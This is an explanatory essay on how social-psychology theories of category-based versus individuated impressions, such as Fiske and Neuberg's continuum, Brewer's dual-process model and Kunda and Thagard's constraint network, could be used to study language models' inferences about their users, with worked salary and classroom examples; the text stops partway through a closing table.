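# Category-based and individuated impressions as a framework for how language models represent their users

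## The question and the concepts it needs

People can form an impression of a stranger in two ways. They can place the stranger in a group, such as nurses, teenagers or Germans, and expect of the stranger what they expect of the group. Or they can go by what the stranger says and does. Social psychologists call the first kind of impression category-based and the second individuated, and since the late 1980s they have built models of how people move from one to the other.

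Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give answers that vary with who seems to be asking. Users often want this, since a child and a physicist need different explanations of gravity. But sometimes they get an answer fitted to a group, possibly one they don't belong to. The psychological models can be used to ask whether such an answer is based on a stereotype, on evidence about the individual, or on something that involves no view of the user.

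### One user, one request

Suppose a user tells a language model that they made eleven costumes for an amateur theater last winter and managed the budget and schedule for them, and asks how to store the leftover fabric. After a few messages about sewing, the user says a company has offered them a job as a project coordinator and asks what starting salary to request. The model suggests a different figure from the one it would have given without those messages.

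One possibility is that the model inferred that the user belonged to a group. Many people associate sewing with women, so the model may have treated the user as a woman and applied an expectation that women earn less. The figure would then drop for anyone the model took for a woman, whatever else they had told it.

The model may instead have learned something about this user. Someone who has kept a budget and a schedule for eleven costumes has already done a small version of the job, which is a modest reason to ask for more. That reason doesn't depend on gender, so a man with the same experience would get the same figure.

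Alternatively, the talk of fabric may have changed the salary figure directly. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) documented this kind of effect in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and named it semantic leakage. When they gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". Hardly anyone holds a stereotype about the jobs of people who like yellow. The word "yellow" led to that answer because American school buses are yellow. In the salary case, words about cloth could similarly make figures typical of the garment trade more likely. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this situation by adding salary questions to real conversations about other matters. They found that the topic predicted the models' advice better than the user's age or gender did.

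A researcher cannot tell from a lower figure alone which of these happened. If more women than men talk to chatbots about sewing, leakage from the topic will lower the average figure for women even if the model never inferred anyone's gender. The topic is then a proxy for gender, because the two are correlated. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher has to change one thing at a time. If the user adds that he is a man, a figure based on inferred gender should change, while one based on the fabric should stay roughly the same. If the user adds that the costumes went far over budget, a figure based on personal evidence should fall.

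### Category, stereotype and individuating information

A category here is a social group to which a perceiver assigns a person, such as an age group, a gender or an occupation. A stereotype is what the perceiver expects of the person because of that assignment, whether or not the expectation is accurate. For example, the expectation that an eighty-year-old is retired is a stereotype, and it is usually correct.

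*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) distinguishes impressions, which are characteristics that a perceiver infers about another person, from stereotypes, which are generalizations about people because of their group membership. An impression can therefore consist almost entirely of a stereotype or contain very little of one.

The last concept is individuating information. Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, define it as anything known about an individual other than their social category. This includes behavior, stated views, personal history and height. In their example, people expect men to be taller than women, then learn that Joan is six feet tall and John is five feet six. Such facts matter to the extent that they are diagnostic, meaning relevant to the judgment being made.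 The costume budget is diagnostic for a coordinator's salary, but the color of the costumes is not.

Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, placed impressions on a single scale according to how much the perceiver uses the person's own attributes. They held that impressions vary along it by degree, without discrete shifts. At the category-based end, the impression depends only on the assigned category. Processes at the individuated end "use a target's particular attributes to the relative exclusion of category membership" (Fiske and Neuberg, quoted in *Harmonic Analysis of Social Cognition*, 2021). Because the exclusion is only relative, the category can still count as one attribute among many, with no special weight.

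The continuum orders impressions of people, so leakage has no place on it. An answer that changed because of the word "fabric" involves no impression of a person. Anyone placing a language model on the continuum first has to show that it formed an impression of the user.

### What a model represents, what it says and what changes its answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It generates each token from its context, which consists of any standing instructions from a company (the system prompt), the user's messages, and the model's earlier replies. The trained network is the same for every user, so the model's only information about a particular user comes from the current conversation, unless the company adds stored notes from earlier chats.

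Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Researchers often read them from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result. If a model infers that a user is elderly and carries that inference forward, the activations must contain some trace of it. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, call a set of such implicit inferences a user model. They report that several chatbots with public weights represent these inferences as linear directions. Roughly, one weighted sum of the activations goes up as the user seems older, another as the user seems wealthier, and so on.

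To find such a direction, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The forum post *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes a typical procedure on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The starting material was 600 conversations with users from four age groups. At the end of each one the experimenters added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", and they recorded the activations at its last token in each of the model's 28 layers. For every layer they then trained classifiers to tell each age group from the rest. Such a classifier computes

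p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the user belongs to the age group. Training consists of finding the w and b that give the best estimates.

A probe that accurately predicts a user's age shows that the activations contain information about age, but not that the model inferred the user's age. Activations also encode the words themselves, so a probe can succeed by detecting phrases such as "my grandchildren". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares user-attribute probes with classifiers that take only the surface text as input and use no pretrained language model. The accuracy of such a classifier is the wording floor, which is high for the best-known user probes.

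Probes also don't show whether the model uses the information. Researchers test this with steering, which replaces h with h + αv while the model is writing. Here v is a direction, such as the probe's own w, and α sets the strength of the steering. If steering along the gender direction changes the recommended salary, gender information in that form can affect the answer. However, strong steering may have effects that the weaker signal in an ordinary chat does not.

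Asking the model what it thinks of the user gives a third kind of evidence, which need not agree with the other two. When Deas and McKeown asked models for their impression of the user, the replies leaned towards "warm" and "competent" almost regardless of the message, while probes recovered the intended impression more consistently. A model can also represent something about the user without using it in its answers. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, found that some could classify a speaker's demographics well but still failed to adapt their answers when instructed to. Leakage, meanwhile, changes answers without a user model. An experiment on representation, use or self-report is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

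### Stated and inferred categories

In most of the human experiments, participants don't have to work out a person's category. According to *Psychology and Neuroscience of Person Perception*, early researchers gave participants a written description of someone's behavior or just a category label, and observed what they assumed about the person. The studies of implicit judgment that Rubinstein and Jussim review mostly follow a similar plan. Participants encounter two people from different groups, such as one Black and one White, sometimes with a vignette that contains highly diagnostic facts. The experimenter then measures a judgment about a trait such as intelligence. Because the category and the personal facts are presented separately, the experimenter can vary one while holding the other constant.

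Freeman and Chwe (2024), in *Social Categorization*, point out that the classic theories all explain what happens after a person has been categorized. Researchers have looked closely at how people arrive at the category only in the past fifteen years or so, mainly by studying how they see faces. They found that categorization happens gradually, over hundreds of milliseconds, and that during this time several categories can be partly active at once and stereotypes already influence the process. In one experiment that Freeman and Chwe describe, participants sorted faces from a series that blended Black and White features. They were more likely to categorize a face as Black if it was shown with a janitor's uniform, and as White if it was shown with a business suit.

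Some chatbot users state their category, for example by writing "I'm a 58-year-old woman", or a stored profile supplies it. Many users provide no such information, so the model can only infer a category from their hobbies, spelling, vocabulary and subject matter. When a model changes its answers according to traits it has inferred, researchers call this implicit personalization. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studies this behavior.

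The cues to the category are hard to separate from the personal evidence because they appear in the same sentences. "I made eleven costumes and kept the budget" hints at a gender and also reports an achievement. A researcher who swaps sewing for woodworking to change the apparent gender also changes the topic, and perhaps the skills shown. First names are a cleaner cue because they signal gender but reveal little about what a person has done, though they can also hint at ethnicity, age or class. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined salary advice with the gender stated outright in one study and signaled only through names in another.

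A model that has to infer a user's category, rather than being told it by an experimenter, may also infer the wrong one or none at all. If two groups of users get the same advice, the model may have inferred the groups but not used them, or it may have failed to infer them. The second explanation is plausible because Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models struggle to infer demographics from a single real conversation.

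A model's guess about a user's category is usually uncertain even when it is correct, and the uncertainty shrinks the guess's effect on the answer. Suppose a model recommends $60,000 to users it knows to be women and $62,000 to users it knows to be men, and averages the two, weighted by probability, when it is unsure. With even odds it recommends $61,000. If the user's sewing hobby raises the probability of "woman" to 0.8, the recommendation becomes 0.8 × 60,000 + 0.2 × 62,000, or $60,400. The hobby lowers the recommendation by only $600, but all of that change comes from the stereotype. A small effect of an implicit cue is therefore compatible with an answer at the category-based end.

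The user of a chatbot also differs from the writer of a text. The 2024 forum post *Language Models Model Us* showed that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, could often guess a writer's gender, education and ethnicity from dating-profile essays. As the post acknowledges, training a model to be an assistant probably gives the current user a special role, so inferences about essay writers may not carry over to that user.

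### How far researchers have applied the psychology

Research on language models has mostly borrowed single ideas from psychology. Deas and McKeown took two dimensions from the stereotype content model, a theory of what stereotypes contain. These are warmth, the intent people perceive in someone, and competence, the ability to act on that intent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) borrowed the contrast between a category cue and the facts of a case. In its vignettes, an authority figure accuses a student or employee of misconduct. Each vignette gives two facts supporting the accusation, two against it, and one sentence about the person's role or category meant to sway the judgment. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), "individuating information" means a survey participant's own responses to three images, from which GPT-4o mini had to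 predict the responses to a fourth. The people in these last two studies are vignette characters or survey participants, not the model's users.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to this question in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They explicitly use "stereotyping" in Fiske and Neuberg's sense of applying a group prototype to an individual regardless of evidence about that individual, and they test whether a user's demographic profile shifts a model's answers towards the group average. They also replace the profile with a dialogue, which is relevant to the difference between stated and inferred categories. However, they compare only end results and do not track how an impression changes as evidence against the category builds up.

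One group has tested a different theory of impressions more fully. Tak (2025) explains in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* that affect control theory, a model from sociology, formalizes how people judge others by who they are, what they do and in what context. *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions* compares language models with the theory's predictions and finds that, in the models' judgments, the identity of the person acting almost entirely outweighs the action. A whole theory can therefore be tested, but this test again concerns people in described scenes.

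For users, the nearest attempt is a 2026 forum post, *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs*. In its tests, the system prompt described the user as, for example, a child or a novice cook, while the user's messages pointed to someone else. The aim was to find signs that the model revised its impression of the user. The results are mixed and rest on a handful of scenarios. They are also hard to interpret, because a model that keeps using simple words with an obvious adult may have failed to detect the mismatch, or may have detected it and followed the system prompt anyway.

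As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the whole framework on a model's inferences about its own user. Such a study would let the model infer a category from the conversation, then supply personal evidence that fits or conflicts with that category. It would track whether the model keeps the category, switches to a better one, or forms an individuated impression of the user.

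## From category to person in psychological models

Fiske and Neuberg's scale is part of the continuum model, a theory of how a perceiver moves from seeing someone as a member of a category to seeing them as an individual. The model describes a series of steps, and most impressions stop at an early one. The perceiver starts with a category and goes further only if the person seems to deserve a closer look and the category fits badly.

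### The continuum model, step by step

Suppose Nadia is taking an evening class in programming when a new student called Walter walks in. He has white hair and a walking stick, and Nadia takes him for an old man without thinking about it. This step, called initial categorization, needs only a few cues, such as appearance or a job title, and produces a category together with its stereotype. Nadia now expects Walter to be retired and bad with computers.

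Walter fits other categories too, such as man and student. According to Fiske and Neuberg, quoted by Moskowitz (2005) in *Dual-Process Models*, the label is likely to come from a cue that the perceiver meets first, can physically see, finds unusual in the setting or already has in mind. White hair, for example, is both visible and unusual in a room of twenty-year-olds.

Whether Nadia thinks any further about Walter depends on her goals. If she never had to deal with him, her impression would stay category-based. But the teacher pairs them for a graded project, so she has a reason to find out what he is like. In this check of personal relevance, the perceiver has already categorized the person and uses her own goals to decide whether to stop there or attend to him further.

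Nadia attends to Walter and collects attributes, which in this model are a person's own characteristics and behavior. She notices that he pauses for a long time before typing and that he asks the teacher to repeat a question. The more she attends to him, the more attributes she can compare with the category.

Nadia next compares Walter's behavior with what she expected of an old man in a programming class. His long pauses and repeated question fit, so she keeps the category and holds it a little more firmly. Fiske and Neuberg call this confirmatory categorization. Her impression now includes things she saw Walter do, but it is still almost entirely a stereotype because she used the stereotype to interpret them. She might have thought a twenty-year-old who paused just as long was being careful. She moves past this stage only if some attribute clearly doesn't fit the category.

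While they plan the project, Walter mentions that he wrote payroll software for a bank for thirty years. This conflicts with Nadia's impression that he is "bad with computers", so she looks for a category that fits both his age and his career. She might choose a subcategory (retired programmer) or a remembered example (her uncle, who maintained a hospital's database). This step, called recategorization, takes the attributes and the failed category as input and produces a new category with its own stereotype. Nadia may now expect Walter to be methodical and out of date. She has changed her mind because of evidence about Walter himself, but her impression is still based on a category.

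If the replacement category fits, the process stops there. But over the following weeks, Nadia learns that Walter writes elegant code but never tests it, wants to make video games, knows the newest tools and misses half the meetings. She has no category for such a person, so she resorts to piecemeal integration, in which she considers his attributes one by one and combines what they imply for the judgment she has to make. To decide whether Walter should write the difficult half of the project, she counts the elegant code in his favor and the missed meetings against him. His age is just another attribute, and it hardly matters for this decision. The resulting impression is at the individuated end of the continuum.

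Two of the model's premises concern the information the perceiver has. *Re-examining dominance of categories in impression formation* (2018) explains that they predict category information will generally have more influence than other information, and that how much more depends largely on how well the other attributes fit the category. The remaining premises concern attention and motive. Attention to the attributes moves a perceiver towards the individuated end, and a motive such as Nadia's grade works by changing how much attention she pays and how she interprets what she finds.

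### Evidence on fit, attention and motive

Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues (1987), in *Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others*, tested the role of fit. In their first experiment, subjects rated the likability of various occupations and, separately, of various traits. In a later session, they rated people described by an occupation and several traits. Some combinations were easy to categorize and others were not, which the researchers confirmed with ratings of how typical each person seemed.

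The researchers then correlated each subject's rating of a person with that subject's earlier ratings of the category and the traits. Someone who dislikes lawyers and also dislikes a lawyer with likable traits is judging mainly by category. The correlations supported a continuum from mainly category-based to mainly attribute-based impressions, and how easily a person could be categorized affected which kind subjects formed. The design's advantage is that it measures each subject's own view of lawyers instead of assuming a shared stereotype. But it shows only which information the final rating followed, and a process without steps could produce the same correlations.

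The second study gives more direct evidence of the steps. Subjects thought aloud while forming their impressions, and without prompting they considered whether the traits fit the occupation. They used the traits more when the fit was poor. Some formed subcategories, made up new categories or compared themselves with the person, which is roughly what recategorization means in the model. Thinking aloud can't capture initial categorization, though, because it happens too quickly for anyone to describe.

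Neuberg and Fiske (1987) reported the main experiments on motive in *Motivational Influences on Impression Formation*. In all three, subjects expected to interact with a young man who had been hospitalized for schizophrenia, and they learned about him from written profiles or videotapes. The researchers made some subjects outcome-dependent, meaning that their performance on a short task would depend partly on him.

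In the first experiment, outcome-dependent subjects based their impressions on the man's own attributes, even under conditions in which people usually go by the label "schizophrenic". When subjects formed individuated impressions, they had also spent more time on the information about his attributes. The second experiment ruled out the possibility that they paid more attention because they had a more positive impression. It also showed that outcome dependency had no effect on how subjects formed impressions when they had only the label, so it leads to individuated impressions only if there is individuating information to attend to. In the third experiment, no subjects were outcome-dependent, but the researchers gave them the goal of forming an accurate impression, which also led to more individuated impressions.

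These results fit a chain in which dependency makes people want to be accurate, wanting to be accurate makes them attend to attributes, and attention makes the impression more individuated. The last link has weaker support because the third experiment manipulated a goal, which could change how people weigh information as well as how long they look at it. All three experiments also used the same label, which has an unusually strong stereotype.

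Moskowitz describes the heuristic-systematic model, a related theory of when perceivers stop putting effort into a judgment. In this model, people keep putting in effort as long as they are less confident than they want to be. Fit and motive can therefore both make Nadia look harder, since Walter's remark about payroll software lowers her confidence in her first impression and the grade raises the confidence she wants.

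Other circumstances change what people want from an impression. *Evolved Motives to Everyday Mentation* lists outcome dependency, personal accountability and severe consequences for being wrong as conditions under which people consider a wider range of information. Time pressure makes them want a quick, simple answer. Depending on someone doesn't always make people more accurate. In *Motivated impressions of a powerholder*, Stevens and Fiske found that people tried harder to be accurate about a powerful person when they needed that person's cooperation on a task, but misperceived that person when they expected to be evaluated by them. Moskowitz points out that people sometimes work hard to preserve a stereotype by explaining away behavior that doesn't fit it.

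### Brewer's two routes

Brewer's dual-process model, published in *Advances in Social Cognition, Volume I* (1988), is two years older than the continuum model and starts with the same steps. A perceiver automatically identifies a few basic features, such as age and sex, and then decides whether the person is relevant. Unlike the continuum model, Brewer argues that the perceiver then takes one of two routes, which store the same information about a person in different forms.

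On the category route, the perceiver compares the person with stored "person types" until one fits. If the first type fits badly, the search moves to more specific types within it rather than to unrelated ones. In Brewer's example, retold by Moskowitz, it might go from "older men" to "businessmen" and then to an uptight, tightfisted boss. The result therefore depends on the starting type. A perceiver who first sees a teenager and then learns that the teenager writes for *Rolling Stone* will probably arrive at "whiz kid", while someone who hears only of a writer for *Rolling Stone* starts from "writer" and may never reach "whiz kid".

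If no subtype fits, the perceiver can treat the person as a special case of the category. Brewer calls this individuation and gives the example of the first woman to anchor a national television news program. Viewers would have learned a lot about her as an individual, but they would have seen her as an unusual news anchor. Brewer's term is easy to confuse with Fiske and Neuberg's, because Brewer's individuation remains on the category route. Fiske and Neuberg's individuated end is closer to what Brewer calls personalization, which belongs to the person route.

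Brewer illustrates the two routes with the sentence "Janet is a nurse". On the category route, the perceiver files Janet under "nurse" and applies their beliefs about nurses to her. On the person route, the perceiver forms an impression of Janet in which being a nurse is one feature, and that feature includes only the aspects of nursing that are characteristic of her. If she is brusque with patients, the perceiver's idea of Janet as a nurse includes brusqueness and may leave out the gentleness in the stereotype.

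The perceiver's purposes determine whether they see someone as a member of a category or as an individual. According to Brewer, personalization requires some emotional investment, either because the other person bears on the perceiver's own identity or because the perceiver's goals depend on them. Surprising facts alone lead to a finer category or a special case. Learning about Walter's career at the bank would lead Nadia to see him as a retired programmer, and she would personalize him only because she needs him for the project.

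Brewer's evidence for separate forms of storage comes largely from memory experiments. In one, Rothbart and colleagues had people read about the traits of a group's members. People organized their memory around individual members when they had only a few items to remember, but around the group when they had many. In the second case, they no longer distinguished one person showing a trait several times from several people showing it once each. Other studies found that people remember surprising facts especially well when the facts all concern one person, but remember them less well than expected facts when they are spread over members of a category. Anyone proposing a single form of storage would have to explain why the same kind of fact has opposite effects. However, these experiments compare individuals with groups, so they don't directly show that people store impressions of two individuals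 in different forms.

### Stereotype and behavior settling together

Kunda and Thagard proposed in 1996 that perceivers use information about the category and the person at the same time, with neither coming first. In their parallel-constraint model, which Thagard and Kunda (1997) explain in *Making Sense of People*, stereotypes, traits and observed behaviors are nodes in a network. Nodes that go together, such as "nurse" and "benevolent", have an excitatory link, so that each makes the other more active, while nodes that conflict have an inhibitory link. The nodes influence one another simultaneously until their activations stop changing, and those that end up active make up the impression.

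The model can explain how a stereotype changes the way people interpret an action. In an experiment by Sagar and Schofield, people interpreted the same push as violent if a Black person did it and as playful if a White person did. In the model's network, the push activates both interpretations. "Black" activates "aggressive", which supports the violent interpretation and suppresses the playful one.

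Thagard and Verbeurgt, in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give a typical formula for updating such a network. On every cycle, each node's activation a changes to

a(1 − d) + net × (1 − a) if net is above 0

a(1 − d) + net × (a + 1) otherwise

where net is the sum of the activations of all linked nodes, each multiplied by the weight of its link. The constant d, for which they suggest 0.05, makes activation decay when nothing supports it. Activations stay between −1 and 1, and the perceiver accepts a node that finishes above 0.

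Nadia's first impression of Walter can serve as a small example, with invented weights. She has observed "old man" and "long pauses", and their activations stay fixed at 1. She has to infer that Walter is bad with computers and that his pauses mean confusion. "Old man" supports "bad with computers" with a weight of 0.05, and "long pauses" supports "confusion" with a weight of 0.02. The two inferences support each other with a weight of 0.05.

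Both inferences start with an activation of 0.01. On the first cycle, the net input to "bad with computers" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0505. Its new activation is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.0505 × 0.99, or about 0.06. The same calculation takes "confusion" to about 0.03. Each now adds slightly more to the other's net input, and over the next several dozen cycles they level off at 0.60 and 0.50.

The payroll software can enter the network as a third observation, with an inhibitory link of −0.15 to "bad with computers". Leaving out one observation or another gives these final activations:

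| What Nadia has observed | Bad with computers | Pauses mean confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Pauses, old man | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pauses, payroll career | −0.77 | −0.27 |
| Pauses, old man, payroll career | −0.69 | −0.22 |

Influence runs in both directions. Walter's age makes his pauses look more like confusion, and the pauses make him look worse with computers even if Nadia doesn't know his age. Once she hears about his career, she rejects both inferences, although his pauses haven't changed.

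Age also has less effect with the payroll career included, raising "bad with computers" by only 0.08, compared with 0.31 without it. Yet the link from "old man" has the same weight in both cases, and Nadia has neither recategorized Walter nor switched to another route. The effect shrinks because activations level off as they approach −1 or 1, so the same input changes a node less when other evidence is already strong. A researcher who sees a stereotype lose influence as personal evidence comes in therefore can't conclude that the perceiver went through the steps of the continuum model.

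Thagard and Kunda cite two findings that they think are difficult for the older models to explain. The first involves the stereotype that construction workers are more aggressive than accountants. When subjects learned that a construction worker and an accountant had each failed to react to an insult, they rated the two as equally unaggressive but still thought the construction worker more likely to punch or curse at someone. Thagard and Kunda explain that the failure to react counted against "aggressive" but did not affect other associations, such as "working class", which has its own link to punching. The older models offer no obvious reason why a stereotype would disappear from one judgment and survive in another. In the second finding, two stereotypes jointly shaped an impression, for example of a feminist bank teller, whereas in the older models one category dominates at a time.

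Kunda and Thagard's computer program, IMP, reproduced the results of many earlier experiments on stereotypes and personal evidence. This gives the model only limited support, because a modeler who can choose the nodes and links can fit many different results. Klein and Sherman (2024) make this criticism in *Measuring the Impact of Multiple Social Cues to Advance Theory*, arguing that network models are too flexible to refute as general accounts. The parallel-constraint model also covers only automatic processes. It doesn't describe how someone notices a prejudiced first impression and deliberately corrects it, or how someone forms a new concept.

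*A Dynamic Interactive Theory of Person Construal* (Freeman and Ambady, 2011) applies the same idea to initial categorization. Its network has four levels: cues from the face, body and voice; categories; stereotypes; and higher-order states such as motives and the task at hand. Most links run both ways. Seeing male features activates "male", which activates "aggressive", which then strengthens "male". A stereotype can therefore influence which category the perceiver settles on, as in the experiment with the janitor's uniform. Every update includes a little random noise, so the same face doesn't always give exactly the same result. The model deals with what a perceiver sees and hears in the first moments and leaves out personal history.

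### What the theories predict for a layered network

In a typical language model, each layer computes a token's activations from that token and the ones before it. By the end of a user's message, a hint at the user's age and a fact about their career can affect the same calculation, even if they came from different messages. In this respect a language model resembles Kunda and Thagard's network more than a perceiver who first categorizes and then looks for attributes. But within one pass, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, whereas Kunda and Thagard's nodes keep sending activation back and forth. The architecture alone therefore doesn't settle which theory fits better, and choosing between them requires testing predictions on which they differ.

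Fiske and Neuberg's single continuum and Brewer's two routes both predict that a category will matter less as a user reveals more about themselves. They differ on what happens to the category inside the model. Suppose a user says she is a nurse and describes how she works over twenty messages. On a continuum, "nurse" would carry the same stereotype throughout, but other evidence would gradually outweigh it. If there are two routes, the model should at some point reorganize its representation so that "nurse" comes to mean what nursing is for this user. A probe that had learned to detect "gentle" in users known only as nurses should then fail on her if she had described herself as brusque, but this would support two routes only if the failure were larger than the word "brusque" alone could explain.

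A reorganization of this kind could be easy to miss. If it happened after five messages in one conversation and after fifteen in another, the average over many conversations would decline smoothly, just as it would with a continuum. A researcher would have to look for a jump within individual conversations.

The second disagreement is about whether categorization comes first. If a model categorizes the user and then uses the category to interpret everything else, the category should be present in lower layers than the interpretation. Suppose a model has inferred a user's age, and the user mentions stopping for a long time before typing. Removing the information about age from the lower layers should change how the model interprets the pauses, but changing that interpretation should not change the inferred age. Kunda and Thagard would expect each to affect the other. Finding age in a lower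 layer wouldn't support either view, since a probe may be detecting only the user's words.

Layers could also act like the cycles of a settling network, with each one bringing the inferences a little closer to agreement. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that the coherence networks they tried settled in fewer than 200 cycles, while Llama-3.2-3B has only 28 layers. A trained layer may do much more than one cycle's work, so these numbers can't be compared directly. But if layers work this way, the model's inferences should be less settled at the last layer for a user whose age and career suggest opposite things than for a user whose facts agree.

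Brewer's model also predicts that the order of the messages matters. A language model that learns first that a user is a teenager, and then that the user writes for a magazine, should form a different impression than if it had learned these facts in the reverse order. In Kunda and Thagard's network, order shouldn't matter as long as the facts lead to only one stable result. However, order can also affect language models for a reason unrelated to categories. The activations at an early token can't depend on what the user says later, so the model has to do any reinterpreting at later tokens. A fair test would therefore also swap two personal facts, neither of which names a category. The results would support Brewer's model only if moving the category made a larger difference than moving an equally informative personal fact.

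Finally, the theories disagree on whether a category has priority because it is a category. Suppose that mentioning the user's gender lowers a model's suggested salary by $2,000, and that mentioning a well-kept budget raises it by $2,000. If categories have priority, a user who mentions both should get a lower suggestion than one who mentions neither. If only the strength of the associations matters, the two effects should roughly cancel out. The cues need to be equally strong on their own, because a strong category cue will outweigh a weak personal fact under any of the theories.

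Klein and Sherman distinguish this claim, which they call category dominance, from inverse relativity, a claim that Brewer shares with Fiske and Neuberg. Inverse relativity means that the more people rely on the category, the less they rely on information about the individual, and vice versa. By contrast, the social judgeability model predicts that personal details can increase stereotyping, because people who have such details feel entitled to judge. In network models, the two influences can rise together, move in opposite directions or be unrelated.

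Ordinary judgments can't test inverse relativity, because a more stereotypical answer may come from more use of the stereotype, less use of the personal evidence, or both. Klein and Sherman's solution is to estimate the influences separately. They had 593 participants classify faces that varied in sex and expression. In the task of classifying faces by gender, their model assumes that a participant uses the facial features marking sex with probability C1. If those don't decide the matter, the participant uses the expression with probability C2, taking a smile as a sign of a woman and a scowl as a sign of a man. Otherwise the participant guesses "woman" with probability g. The probability of calling a smiling male face a man is then

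C1 + (1 − C1)(1 − C2)(1 − g)

Suppose g is 0.5. A participant with C1 = 0.6 and C2 = 0.5 and a participant with C1 = 0.4 and C2 = 0, who ignores expressions, both call 70 percent of smiling male faces men. When male faces are scowling, both cues point to "man", so the first participant says "man" 90 percent of the time, while the second still says it 70 percent of the time. Researchers could test a language model the same way by combining each category with personal evidence for and against the stereotype. They could then see whether more evidence about the individual reduces the use of the category or is simply added to it.

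### Motive and limited attention

Some parts of the human theories have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Nadia looked more closely at Walter because she wanted a good grade, but a chatbot gains or loses nothing during a conversation if it misjudges a user. It also doesn't decide whether the user is relevant enough to deserve attention. An instruction in the prompt to judge the user accurately might have an effect similar to a motive, but the model would receive it as more text. It is even harder to find a counterpart for emotional investment, Brewer's trigger for personalization.

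Limited attention works differently in people and language models, partly because the word has two meanings. People have limited attention, and putting someone in a category saves them the effort of looking more closely. In a language model, "attention" is the calculation by which one token draws on earlier ones. It gives some tokens more weight than others, so a model can neglect a fact about its user. But every token passes through the same layers whether or not the model has assigned the user to a category, so relying on the stereotype saves no computation in that pass. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can devote more or less of it to a user, which is closer to human effort. Written reasoning could also allow the kind of deliberate correction that Kunda and Thagard leave out of their model.

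If a language model favors categories, the reason is more likely to be its training than a need to save effort. Category words may have been good predictors in the text it learned from, or people rating its answers may have preferred those that suited a typical member of the group. Fiske and Neuberg expect people who are busy with a second task to rely more on stereotypes, because attending to attributes takes effort. But giving a model a second task in the same prompt should not have this effect, unless the extra text makes personal facts about the user harder for the model to pick out than the category.

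## Weighing a category against personal evidence

Nadia thought Walter was bad with computers before she had seen a line of his code. The psychological theories explain how she came to think so and what might change her mind, but not how much his age should count. If she can express her judgment as a number, she can use statistics to work that out. The answer depends on how much old men differ from one another and on how much of Walter's work she has seen.

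### The best estimate

Suppose Nadia wants to estimate Walter's programming skill on a scale from 0 to 100. Old men who take such classes have an average skill of 40 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them are between 30 and 50. Nadia can also score the exercises Walter hands in, but a single score is unreliable because he might get lucky or misread the question. One person's scores vary around their true skill with a standard deviation of 20.

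Call the group's mean m, the variance within the group t², and the variance of the noise s². If Nadia has scored n exercises and their average is x, her best estimate is

(1 − w)m + wx, where w = t²/(t² + s²/n)

The evidence weight w is the share of the judgment that comes from Walter's own work, and the rest comes from the category average. "Best" means having the smallest average squared error over many students. The formula assumes that skill and noise both follow bell curves, that luck on one exercise is independent of luck on the next, and that Nadia knows m, t and s.

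The formula balances two sources of error. Walter's true level differs from the group's mean, and such differences have variance t² among old men. His average score over n exercises also differs from his true level because of noise, which has variance s²/n. Giving his average weight w and the group's mean weight 1 − w produces an expected squared error of (1 − w)²t² + w²s²/n, and the w in the formula minimizes this sum.

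Walter's exercises average 80. After one exercise, w is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48. The table continues the calculation. Its last three columns give the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) over many old men for someone who uses only the category, only the exercises, or the best mixture.

| Exercises | Evidence weight | Estimate for Walter | Error, category only | Error, exercises only | Error, both |
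|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 48 | 10 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 72 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |

An ideal perceiver therefore moves along Fiske and Neuberg's continuum just by collecting evidence, without deciding to stop using the category. With no exercises, w is 0 and the estimate is purely category-based. As the exercises add up, w approaches 1 and the category affects the estimate less and less.

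The table also shows why using a category isn't an error in itself. If Nadia ignored Walter's age after one exercise, she would put his skill at 80. Someone who did that with every old man would be off by 20 points on average, twice as much as someone who never looked at the exercises. So when a demographic profile pulls a language model's answers towards the group average, that alone doesn't show that the model made a mistake. A model that knows little else about a user should be pulled to some extent, so whether it made a mistake depends on how far it was pulled.

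The formula seems to disagree with Fiske and colleagues' finding that people use someone's traits more when the traits fit the category badly. In the formula, w depends only on t, s and n, so four exercises averaging 45 get the same weight as four averaging 80.

The disagreement disappears if the category has subgroups. Suppose 5 percent of the old men are retired programmers with an average skill of 80 and the other 95 percent average 38, with a standard deviation of 10 in each subgroup. The overall average is still about 40. Four exercises averaging 80 raise the probability that Walter is a retired programmer from 5 to about 81 percent, and the best estimate of his skill becomes 76 instead of 60. If the exercises averaged 45, he would almost certainly belong to the larger subgroup. Recategorization can therefore also be statistically sound, because surprising evidence has more influence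 when it changes which average applies to him.

### Three faults

Nadia can still use the category badly. She may have the wrong group mean, for example if she believes that old men in programming classes average 20. She may give Walter's evidence the wrong weight, for example by sticking to 0.2 however many exercises she sees. Or she may read the same behavior differently because of his age, and give his code 60 points where she would have given a twenty-year-old 80 for it. These faults have different effects as evidence comes in:

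| Nadia's fault | 1 exercise | 4 exercises | 16 exercises | No limit |
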